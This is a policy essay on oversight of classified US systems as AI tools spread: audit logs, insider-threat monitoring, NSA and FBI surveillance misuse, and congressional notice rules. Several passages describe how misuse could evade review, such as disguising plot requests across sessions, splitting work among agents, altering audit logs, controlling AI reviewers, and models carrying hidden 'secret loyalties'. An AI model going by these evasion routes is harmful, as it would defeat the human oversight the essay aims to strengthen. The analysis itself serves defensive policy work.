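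This is essentially the separate-collections method, and the evidence above suggests it is a good one. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, one of the suppliers, told German what would happen if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." German does not report who decides what goes into each library or how many officials can search several at once. Those details determine how many people are in the same position as the four in the example.

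The department's own platform, GenAI.mil, had attracted more than a million users by April 2026, but only for unclassified work. A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels and declined to discuss their architecture. In February, Anthropic was the only AI company with models available in classified settings, through third parties, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. By May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight others for its classified networks, according to Just Security, quoted in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Federal News Network's commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that security incidents could result if retrieval in such systems fails to enforce classification and access controls.

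Need-to-know limits would be harder to enforce on a model trained on secrets. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan, reported in March 2026, for companies to train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports. Until then, models had read classified documents but had not been trained on them. Once a model has learned a document's contents, there is no separate document to withhold. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military users without the right clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. It is also unclear who would control a model trained on several institutions' secrets. A panel covered by OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* raised this question about government laboratories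 and found existing frameworks poorly suited to resolving it.

The Department of War has made it harder for data holders to refuse requests. In a January speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth complained that "too much of our data is stranded". His memo authorises the Chief Digital and AI Office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies the office's request must justify the refusal within seven days to an under secretary, who can resolve the matter or refer it to the Deputy Secretary. A new board can also waive non-statutory requirements. It presumably cannot set aside a presidential order, but some of the rules on compartments are the department's own, including the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program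 Policy* (2024).

Need-to-know still formally applies, because the memo refers to security guidelines. In practice, though, the memo shifts the burden from the person who wants the data to the person who holds it. This may well help analysts find warnings that would otherwise go unread, as the September 11 commission wanted. It also means that an official seeking data for improper ends could work through one central office, backed by the department's leadership, instead of persuading each holder separately.

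## How use is logged and reviewed

Vetting and need-to-know rules mostly apply before an official uses a system. An audit log records what the official does with it, so it comes closer than either to limiting the official's power. But a log usually reveals misuse only after it has happened, and it is effective only if someone who can act on the findings reads it.

### From login to consequence

When an intelligence officer searches a database of intercepted messages for a state governor's name, the system must first establish who she is, usually from a smart card and a PIN. Every later log entry depends on this. If an aide runs the search for her, the log will name the aide, and if a whole team shares one account, the log won't identify anyone. AI agents make identification harder because an agent may act under its own account, with no link to the person who set it to work. *The 2026 Singapore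 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing such agents.

Next the system records the account, the time, the search term and the results. It records only what its designers specified. The entry is more useful if the officer must type a reason before seeing any results, because a reviewer can then compare the reason with the search.

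Each log entry must be stored where the user it records can't change it. A common design immediately sends a copy to a separate server that accepts additions but no edits. Some designs also include in each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. An administrator who controls the whole system can still recalculate the fingerprints from the altered entry onwards, unless someone else holds a copy of the originals. Switching logging off is simpler, and a whistleblower alleges that someone did this at the National Labor Relations Board.

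Software then scans the entries for anything unusual, such as a very large download or a search on the officer's own phone number. A reviewer reads the entries that set off an alert, perhaps with a random sample of the rest, and may ask the officer to explain them. A search on the governor could be proper if a foreign intelligence service is targeting him, so the reviewer needs to know what the officer is working on.

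Finally, someone must be able to suspend the user's access, discipline her or refer the case to prosecutors. This is straightforward if she is a junior analyst but difficult if she runs the agency, because the reviewers work for her.

### The insider-threat programme

President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leaks. It required every agency that uses classified networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats, and it created a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to write common standards. The standards, issued in November 2012, require each agency to put a senior official in charge, monitor users on classified networks, train staff to report warning signs, and combine information from security, personnel and counterintelligence files.

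A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified networks, requires agencies to be able to monitor users in much more detail than an ordinary log provides. They must be able to record keystrokes, take screenshots, read emails and chats, and track a file after someone renames or moves it. Agencies generally set triggers that determine when the software collects this much detail.

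In theory, this would be more than enough to reconstruct what the cleared officers did in Forethought's coup scenario. But analysts have to know what to look for. The national policy defines an insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorised access to harm the security of the United States, and gives as examples espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure and the loss of government resources or capabilities. A coup would surely qualify as harm. Still, a programme that was created in response to a leak will tend to watch for copying, printing and foreign contacts, and an officer could attack an army network from an authorised terminal without doing any of these.

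The order also puts each agency head in charge of the agency's programme, so monitoring is far more effective for subordinates than for the head. A leader could even use the programme against critics, since the screenshots that reveal a leaker would also reveal an employee drafting a complaint to Congress. The order forbids agencies to use the programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but officials inside the agency would be the first to judge whether a disclosure was protected.

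### What the NSA's audits caught

In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, Senator Charles Grassley asked the National Security Agency how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported twelve substantiated cases since the start of 2003 and two investigations that were still open.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Delay before discovery |
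|---|---|---|
| The person's own account, including polygraph tests | 5 | up to seven years |
| Audit of search records | 4 | four days in one case, within the same year in the rest |
| Report by a colleague | 1 | about five years |
| Not stated | 2 | unclear |

Most of the cases involved someone checking on a partner or a former partner. One serviceman searched six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another man listened to women's phone calls for about five years, until one of them told a government employee that she suspected him. A third admitted in 2011, with a polygraph coming up, that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004.

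When the audits caught misuse, they caught it quickly, but more of the cases came to light because the person responsible disclosed it. Those five people might never have appeared in the letter if they had said nothing, and the letter cannot show how many others kept quiet.

The consequences were fairly mild. Of the nine civilians, seven resigned or retired before the disciplinary process ended, and the letter mentions no prosecutions. In two cases the agency couldn't establish whether anyone had referred the matter to the Justice Department.

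None of the twelve appears to have had a political motive, which limits what we can infer from the audits about misuse by a senior official. A reviewer can see at once that a girlfriend's phone number has no plausible connection with foreign intelligence, but a director who wanted a senator's messages would presumably supply a reason.

Snowden, a systems administrator, exposed a different weakness. Officials told Reuters in 2013 that his site in Hawaii had not yet installed the agency's newer monitoring software. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule that barred administrators from copying certain data alone. He also announced plans to cut the number of administrators by about 90% by automating their work. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had neither effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges nor fully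 installed the technology to oversee them.

The two-person rule is a stronger safeguard than a log because it operates before any harm occurs. Cutting the number of administrators leaves fewer people who could steal a database, but also fewer who might notice that a superior had ordered something improper, and each remaining administrator can do more alone.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The fullest public evidence on whether logging and review change behaviour comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. This includes messages Americans send them, and FBI staff can search the collected communications using an American's name or phone number. With a few exceptions, such a search is lawful only if the user has specific facts suggesting it will find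 foreign intelligence.

According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), around 2016 lawyers in the department's National Security Division, who audit the searches from outside the FBI, found that a growing number broke the rules. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, partly because the FBI did not adequately record why its staff had searched for Americans.

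The FBI then required a reason for each search, but let users choose one from a menu. The Justice Department continued to report serious violations in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff had searched for members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They searched for the donors in batches, using a feature that let a user run many names under a single justification.

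These searches show how easily someone with ordinary access can use a surveillance tool on people involved in politics, but they don't show a plot. The department's lawyers blamed many of the FBI's violations on staff who misunderstood the legal standard, and others on software that searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out.

| Period | FBI searches about Americans | Changes to the rules |
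|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 to Nov 2020 | 852,894 | users already had to give a reason |
| Dec 2020 to Nov 2021 | 2,964,643 | software leaves out Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve large batches |
| Dec 2021 to Nov 2022 | 119,383 | deputy director approves searches about politicians and the press |
| Dec 2022 to Nov 2023 | 57,094 | escalating penalties; lawyers approve all batches |
| Dec 2023 to Nov 2024 | 5,518 | new law requires prior approval and an audit of every search |
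| 2025 | 7,413 | no major change |

The 2025 figure comes from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The 2021 peak is misleading because most of the increase came from one investigation into foreign hackers. Even so, the 2022 count is 86% below the 2020 count. Much of that fall followed the change in the software's default setting, which stopped people from searching the data by accident. The count fell by more than half in 2023, and by another 90% around the time the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act became law in 2024.

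Compliance improved as well. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of a sample of searches from 2020 and early 2021 met the legal standard, and 96% of a sample from the following period. Those samples included data collected under other parts of the surveillance act, so they are not strictly comparable with later results. In the first year of the new law, the Justice Department checked all 9,089 searches, counting repeats, that the FBI had labelled as being about Americans, and found 127 that broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, including 37 because of typing errors and 18 because the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a more recent compliance rate of 98.9%.

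Several officials told the inspector general that review now also deters staff from searches they ought to run, because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of what some call "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who run searches said they held back themselves, and nobody has properly studied what caused the decline shown in the table. If the officials are right, though, some of that decline represents missed threats.

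### Where the FBI's reviews would miss a senior official

Reviewers can check only the searches that the system records. In August 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main database that let users pick out the messages of particular people who were in contact with a target. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but the system had kept no record of individual uses. They thought most of the searches were probably lawful but could not check.

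The problem may be ongoing. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, cites press reports of a classified 2026 court opinion about a second FBI filter of this kind and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. If the reports are accurate, the published counts for 2025 are too low, and the compliance rate leaves out unlogged searches.

A senior official might also influence who approves searches. The deputy director and a senior FBI lawyer must both approve searches about elected officials, candidates, political organisations and the media. The 2024 law bars political appointees from the process, but the FBI told the inspector general that its director is the only political appointee in the bureau. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, yet the FBI classed his appointment as a career one. An administration can therefore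 bring in an outsider to approve searches about its opponents without breaking the law's rule on political appointees.

The inspector general reported no violations of that rule, and no search labelled as sensitive failed the legal standard in the year under review. Bongino declined a voluntary interview, and the inspector general did not try to compel one, mainly because Bongino had held the post for only a few weeks of that period. Sensitive searches have since increased, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog. The board's staff wrote the report, which lists a single board member, and the board could not vote on it because it had no quorum.

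Managers can weaken a review without altering the log. The unit of the FBI's internal audit office that checks these searches had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. In spring 2025 the FBI moved the office into another division and eliminated the position of its head. Justice Department lawyers also check the searches, and the department's Office of the Inspector General wants them to keep reviewing every search about an American. Under the 2024 law as passed, their duty to do so would end by 20 April 2026.

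Other FBI powers get much less scrutiny. GAO (2026) examined the bureau's assessments, which are inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the assessment rules, and it acknowledges that this probably undercounts them. The Justice Department audits a sample of the national security assessments at each field office, but only about once every four years. An official who wanted to investigate an opponent might therefore prefer an assessment to a Section 702 search.

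### The chance of catching misuse

A simple model shows which of these weaknesses matters most. Let r be the share of sessions that someone reviews, and d the chance that a reviewer recognises misuse in a session that contains it. The chance of detecting any one misuse session is then rd. If a person misuses the system in n sessions and each outcome is independent, the chance that all n go undetected is (1 − rd)^n.

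This assumes that the log is intact and that its reader is free to report what it contains. Let q be the chance that both are true. The chance of detection is then:

q[1 − (1 − rd)^n]

The table uses a review rate of 1% throughout. The other values are illustrative, since no agency publishes them.

| Misuse sessions (n) | Obvious misuse, sound log and reader (d = 0.5, q = 1) | Obvious misuse, doubtful log or reader (d = 0.5, q = 0.2) | Disguised misuse, sound log and reader (d = 0.01, q = 1) |
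|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 92% | 18% | 5% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 20% | 39% |

The column for obvious misuse with a sound log fits a junior employee reasonably well. Even with light sampling, reviewers will probably eventually catch someone who keeps looking up an ex-girlfriend. But the chance of detection doesn't pass one half until the 139th session, and a plotter may need far fewer sessions.

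If q is 0.2, the chance of detection can't exceed 20%, however much misuse occurs and however many sessions are reviewed. Even if the agency reviewed every session instead of one in a hundred, fifty sessions of obvious misuse would still go undetected four times out of five. The value of q may well be that low for an agency head who appoints the reviewers and can order changes to the system, whereas it is close to 1 for a junior analyst. For the most senior people, the reviewers' independence therefore matters more than the number of sessions they review, which is the argument for keeping logs outside the chain of command.

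The model overstates the chance that repeated reviews will catch misuse, because it treats each review as independent. A reviewer who accepts an official's explanation once will probably accept it again. The model also leaves out how long reviews take. The 2024 law gave the Justice Department up to 180 days to audit an FBI search, but the officers in Forethought's scenario needed to fool the army for only a day or so, so an audit could come too late to stop them.

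### What a log of AI use would record

The FBI's log needs little more than a search term, a reason and an approval. A log of AI use would have to hold a good deal more:

- every prompt and answer in full, because a request for a speech and a request for a forged order may differ by a few words;
- every action the model takes with its tools, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message, since one prompt can set off thousands of them;
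- the computing power each job consumes, which could expose an unexplained training run or a large number of agents working for one person;
- the purpose, which the user should state before starting and tie to a particular assignment;
- the exact version of the model, including any extra training and any safeguards that someone has switched off.

If the log doesn't record the model version, a reviewer can't tell whether an official used the ordinary model or one without guardrails. Records of computing use matter most for detecting secret loyalties, because building one into a model takes training that should show up in those records.

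Classified systems may not keep all this. Many of those German described delete each session when it ends. Deletion protects the compartments, but it also destroys the evidence unless the agency keeps a separate copy. A full copy is itself extremely sensitive. In the earlier example of a model connected to three compartments, a log of sessions by the four most widely cleared users would contain material from all three, so only those four could lawfully read it. The agency would have to admit an outside reviewer to all three compartments or let the four check each other.

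Even a complete log may not look suspicious. Over two months, an official might ask a model which army units depend on a single radio relay, then ask for a summary of the law on emergency powers, and later for calm, authoritative messages to commanders for an exercise. Each request has an innocent explanation, and the official might make dozens of unrelated ones as well. If 60 sessions served a plot and reviewers sampled 1% of them, they would read fewer than one on average. The chance that they would read at least two is about 12%, so they would probably have no pattern to notice. The table therefore gives disguised misuse a low value of d.

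Reviewers would do better to read everything one person had done over several months, grouped by subject. An official could respond by dividing the work among aides or agents, so the log would have to link their sessions to whoever gave the instructions. The workload would also be heavy. If a million users each had ten sessions a week, reading 1% of the sessions for five minutes each would occupy about 208 full-time reviewers, not counting the time needed to link related sessions.

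AI could review the logs instead of people, and might spot connections between sessions that a tired human would miss. Casper and Mindermann note that developers already use AI to oversee AI internally, and warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify such arrangements. An AI reviewer could raise r to 100% and perhaps improve d, but it would not improve q if the official under review could choose the model, write its instructions or exempt certain accounts.

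## How Congress oversees secret programmes

Nobody in the executive branch can appoint or dismiss a member of Congress, whereas an agency head can choose the people who review the agency's logs. Congress can also remove a president as a last resort. But it can act only on what it learns in time, and most of that information comes from the agencies it oversees.

### The duty to inform

Before the mid-1970s, officials briefed a few committee leaders on intelligence work, often cursorily. After the press exposed abuses by the agencies, each chamber set up an intelligence committee, and Congress gradually made informing them a legal duty. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the President must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. These activities can start without the committees' approval.

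The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts the same duty on agency heads, who must also hand over material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity. But they only have to do so as far as "due regard" for sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" allows. Another clause bars agencies from withholding information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. Agencies can cite the "due regard" provision and committees can cite the bar on withholding, so in practice they often bargain.

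Each intelligence agency decides which of its activities it must report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). It then generally has 14 days to notify the committees. The officers in Forethought's scenario would have finished long before that deadline. Official examples of reportable activities include those that the President specifically directs and new ways of collecting intelligence that depart significantly from earlier practice. An agency that began sifting intercepted messages with a frontier model would arguably have to report it, but an official who quietly used an existing model on a new target might not.

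### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must first determine that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must name every agency that will take a significant part. In an emergency the President can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute.

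Both intelligence committees normally receive the President's finding before a covert action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the President may tell only the Gang of Eight. Four of the eight come from each party, so a president can't use this rule to tell only allies. The President must give the eight written reasons for the restriction and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. Within 180 days the President must either show the finding to both committees in full or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The President can send new statements without limit, so the restriction can last indefinitely.

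The law also lets a president tell nobody in Congress beforehand, as long as the committees are informed "in a timely fashion" afterwards. Ronald Reagan tested an earlier version of this rule in January 1986, when he signed a finding on arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 but kept the phrase "in a timely fashion".

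Even members who receive restricted notice may be unable to do much with it. In July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance without warrants, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. The public learned of the programme more than two years later, from the *New York Times*. A senator given a description of an AI model's cyber capabilities, with no staff to consult, would probably find it even harder to evaluate.

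Any of the eight, including such a senator, could still take the drastic step of revealing a plot from the floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. The chamber's ethics committee could investigate the disclosure. This may be the most useful power the eight have against an actual coup, provided that someone has told them the truth.

A domestic plot might never trigger a notice to Congress. The legal definition of covert action covers only efforts to influence conditions abroad, and the law forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. A president therefore could not lawfully sign a finding to have AI agents break into an opposition party's network, and without a finding the Gang of Eight would receive no notice. The President must also report illegal intelligence activities to the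 committees, but a president who had ordered one would have to report his own wrongdoing.

Military operations mostly fall outside these rules. The covert-action law exempts "traditional military activities", a phrase it does not define, and the armed services and appropriations committees oversee them instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that these committees typically do not hear in advance about sensitive operations that support a larger military campaign. Congress has complained that the armed forces overuse the label "operational preparation of the environment" and so avoid oversight by the intelligence committees. The plotters in Forethought's scenario, military officers with cyber tools, could try to use this label for early work on a network.

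### Special access programmes and waived notice

Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from starting a new special access programme until 30 days after the defence committees are notified. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defence. The same provision required annual reports on each programme's milestones and costs, but that requirement ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code. The committees can still ask for the information when they consider the budget.

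The defence secretary may leave information out of a report if he decides that including it would harm national security, and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each of the six panels. Officials call such a programme "waived". At most twelve members receive the details, and fewer if one person leads both an appropriations committee and its subcommittee. As written, the waiver applies to the contents of reports but not to the 30-day notice, so the full committees should at least learn that the programme exists.

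The Pentagon protects some other programmes with "alternative compensatory control measures", a separate set of access restrictions with the same kind of waiver. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, describes a further exception that lets the secretary start at once and tell the committees within ten days if a 30-day wait would cause exceptionally grave harm. The same law bars the secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes.

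| Activity | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity other than covert action | both intelligence committees | generally within 14 days of the agency's decision to report |
| Especially sensitive intelligence activity, by custom | the "Four Corners": the two leaders of each intelligence committee | no fixed time |
| Covert action | both intelligence committees | normally before it starts |
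| Covert action with restricted notice | Gang of Eight, plus any other leaders the President adds | normally before it starts |
| New special access programme | defence committees | at least 30 days before it starts |
| Waived details of a special access programme | at most twelve committee leaders | in place of the ordinary report |

All these rules depend on an agency recognising that it has a programme or activity to report. A model that a department buys under an ordinary contract for thousands of staff is not a special access programme. If a contractor then switched off the model's safeguards for five senior users, the department might regard the change as a technical setting and not tell Congress.

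### Money, subpoenas and inspectors general

Congress can also refuse to fund secret programmes. Intelligence agencies may generally spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised, and not on activities for which it has denied funds. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding. Agencies have some flexibility. For example, they can move money to a more urgent activity if they notify the committees. Most of the figures are in classified annexes, so the committees' members and staff do nearly all the checking.

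Congress's control of spending works best against expensive projects. A government data centre for training models would need a large appropriation, which someone would have to justify. But an official who already has access to a finished model may need no new money to misuse it.

Committees can hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas. If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and has often declined when the President supported the refusal. The chamber can sue instead, which may take years. A committee led by the President's party might not issue a subpoena at all.

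Inspectors general work inside the agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency head, so they are the closest to independent reviewers of the logs. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees, so the inspector general told them it existed, and they obtained it within weeks. But presidents can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

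### Who in Congress may see secrets

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (updated May 2026) sets out the current limits. Each House member may have two cleared personal staff, neither of whom may have access to sensitive compartmented information. Each senator may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, with a few other exceptions. Committee chairs decide which committee posts need clearances. House members and staff must swear an oath not to disclose classified information without authority. Senators take no such oath, although their cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements.

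Very few staff can help a member understand a compartmented programme. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that 284 Senate staff had TS/SCI clearances in April 2019 and that only 37 senators had staff who could see compartmented material. These figures are old, and the House published none. The executive branch investigates staff and grants their clearances, so Congress relies on the agencies it oversees to clear its own staff.

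Congressional staff, like officers, need more than a clearance to see classified information. They must also have a need to know. POGO describes a standing disagreement over who decides this. Congressional rules leave the decision to the relevant congressional office, while the executive branch leaves it to the agency that produced the information. The agency starts with an advantage because it has the documents. A committee that disagrees with the agency must persuade it, threaten its budget or issue a subpoena.

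Members of Congress also restrict each other's access to secrets. When a representative outside the House Intelligence Committee asks to see its classified material, the chair decides after consulting the senior minority member. The committee can give full access, partial access, only a briefing or nothing. It can also forbid notes and limit access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee's rules are more open. They let any House member review its material on request, though staff must have a clearance and a need to know.

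### A dozen members and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, predates all of these laws. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and the Army hid much of the early spending in broad items of the military budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking.

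The Manhattan Project's managers told congressional leaders about it when they needed more money. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders, who agreed to get the funds approved without awkward questions. Four senators had a similar briefing in June. In 1945 officials took five House members to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them, Albert Engel, had threatened to challenge the spending publicly. By then about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress knew what the project was for. Truman received a full briefing only after he became President that April.

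Leaders of both parties chose not to press for more information because they supported the war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A president who called a secret AI project a race with China could expect some of the same deference. But the bomb's builders had to keep asking Congress for money, which eventually forced them to tell someone. Private companies now pay for the most capable AI models, so a government could obtain one without asking Congress for anything close to what it cost to build.

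### The CIA and the Senate's computers

When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's detention programme, it had staff with security clearances, millions of pages of records and a legal right to information, but it had started late. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods in August 2002 and told the committee's two leaders that September. The other members were not told until September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush made the programme public.

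The committee opened its full investigation in 2009. The CIA insisted that Senate staff read its records in a CIA building, on computers the agency supplied, with a separate part of the network for the committee's work. In 2010 CIA personnel removed more than 900 documents or pages that the agency had already given to the staff. In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told the committee's leaders that his officers had searched the Senate's part of the network. The officers wanted to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of the committee's criticisms. The agency's acting chief lawyer also referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

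Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the Senate floor in March 2014 that the CIA may have violated the constitutional separation of powers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the Senate's files, and that the CIA's referral of committee staff to prosecutors rested on inaccurate information. CIA director John Brennan apologised. The Justice Department did not open a criminal investigation of either side, and a CIA review board recommended no discipline. The committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogations that December, twelve years after they began.

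Congress eventually made the facts public, with help from an inspector general who found against his own agency. But nobody faced serious consequences, and the CIA had been able to watch its overseers because it ran the computers they worked on. The same problem would arise if a committee used an agency's AI system to search that agency's logs. The agency could see every question and might be able to alter the answers, which is one argument for giving legislators their own frontier models.

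### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI will make all this oversight harder. In an essay for Just Security, she describes national security decisions as a black box, because officials classify so much, courts usually defer to the executive, and Congress has few staff with the right expertise. Many AI systems are black boxes too, since even their programmers can't fully explain how they reach a recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in secret, outsiders can't see the decision, and the insiders who make it may not understand it.

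*Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book published by the Miller Center, describes how AI makes it harder for the people who are supposed to check the executive to do so. Agency lawyers can question an official about the reasons for an operation, but they can't easily find out which factors an algorithm gave weight to or whether a contractor trained it on unlawfully collected data. Influence shifts towards engineers, who may have no training in law or policy. Deeks notes that even without AI, the office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood the NSA's surveillance tools and misdescribed them to the court that supervises their use.

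Congress has struggled to understand technically complex programmes even when it had access to them, and Deeks thinks it was "woefully undereducated about AI" before mid-2023. When something goes wrong, secrecy already makes it hard to tell which agency was responsible. With AI, the model's developer, the contractor who adapted it and the official who relied on it may also be responsible, and each can blame the others. Deeks also thinks AI may weaken informal checks such as leaks and rivalry between agencies.

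Deeks proposes several remedies. Congress could pass a statute, modelled on the covert-action law, to govern high-risk national security AI, or at least require the executive to report how it uses such systems. It could also create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff. The executive could have several agencies review risky systems, as earlier administrations did for targeted killings. Deeks adds that allies, states and technology companies can press the agencies to behave lawfully when they have information or infrastructure the agencies need.

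Deeks worries mainly about error, bias and groupthink, and is careful not to accuse officials of bad intent. Her remedies suit those problems better than a deliberate plot by officials. A statute modelled on the covert-action law would probably share its weaknesses, including restricted notice and reliance on the President to report. Allies can exert pressure only while they have something to withhold or can see some of what is happening. The joint committee looks more promising, because its staff would work for Congress and could learn what to ask for before a crisis.

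The difficulty of understanding how an AI model works hinders oversight of some kinds of misuse more than others. To find out whether a general had asked a model to forge an order, a committee would need the general's prompts and the model's answers, which its staff could read without knowing how the model works. A secret loyalty in the model is much harder to uncover, because the evidence may exist only in the model's behaviour under rare conditions. Finding it would take technical experts who could test the model themselves.

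### What Congress has learned about frontier AI

Some of Congress's recent information has come directly from AI companies. In April 2026, according to an Axios report relayed by Anews, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models and the danger to critical infrastructure. Anthropic was then holding back its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at exploiting security flaws, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Members also watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed, which Representative August Pfluger called "very scary".

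Briefings like these give Congress a source of information that agency heads don't control. But the companies volunteered them, and can describe what a model can do much better than how a particular official uses it on a classified network.

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release. An executive order earlier that month had made such tests voluntary.

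There is good reason to be cautious about the claim. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and the NSA declined to comment. An unnamed official confirmed a narrower version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In that version, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had found some vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and particular conditions. More than 100 security experts and executives told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

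Even the narrower version matters here, because access lists, permission checks and audit logs all run on computers, and a model that finds flaws in classified systems might help its user get round them. The user could perhaps read a compartment's files without being on its access list, or alter the audit log afterwards. The testers were looking for flaws to fix. The NSA later lost access to the model, Mythos, during the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

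Warner has also pressed for rules on how the government uses AI. In a statement carried by the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*, he said that the intelligence committees had sought "rigorous, consistent, and transparent standards" from administrations of both parties, especially where AI could affect Americans' basic rights or lead to deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise to use AI for "all lawful purposes" did little to reassure him because, in his view, the Pentagon's leaders had routinely sidelined career military lawyers. If those lawyers have no influence, the officials who want to use a model also decide what is lawful.

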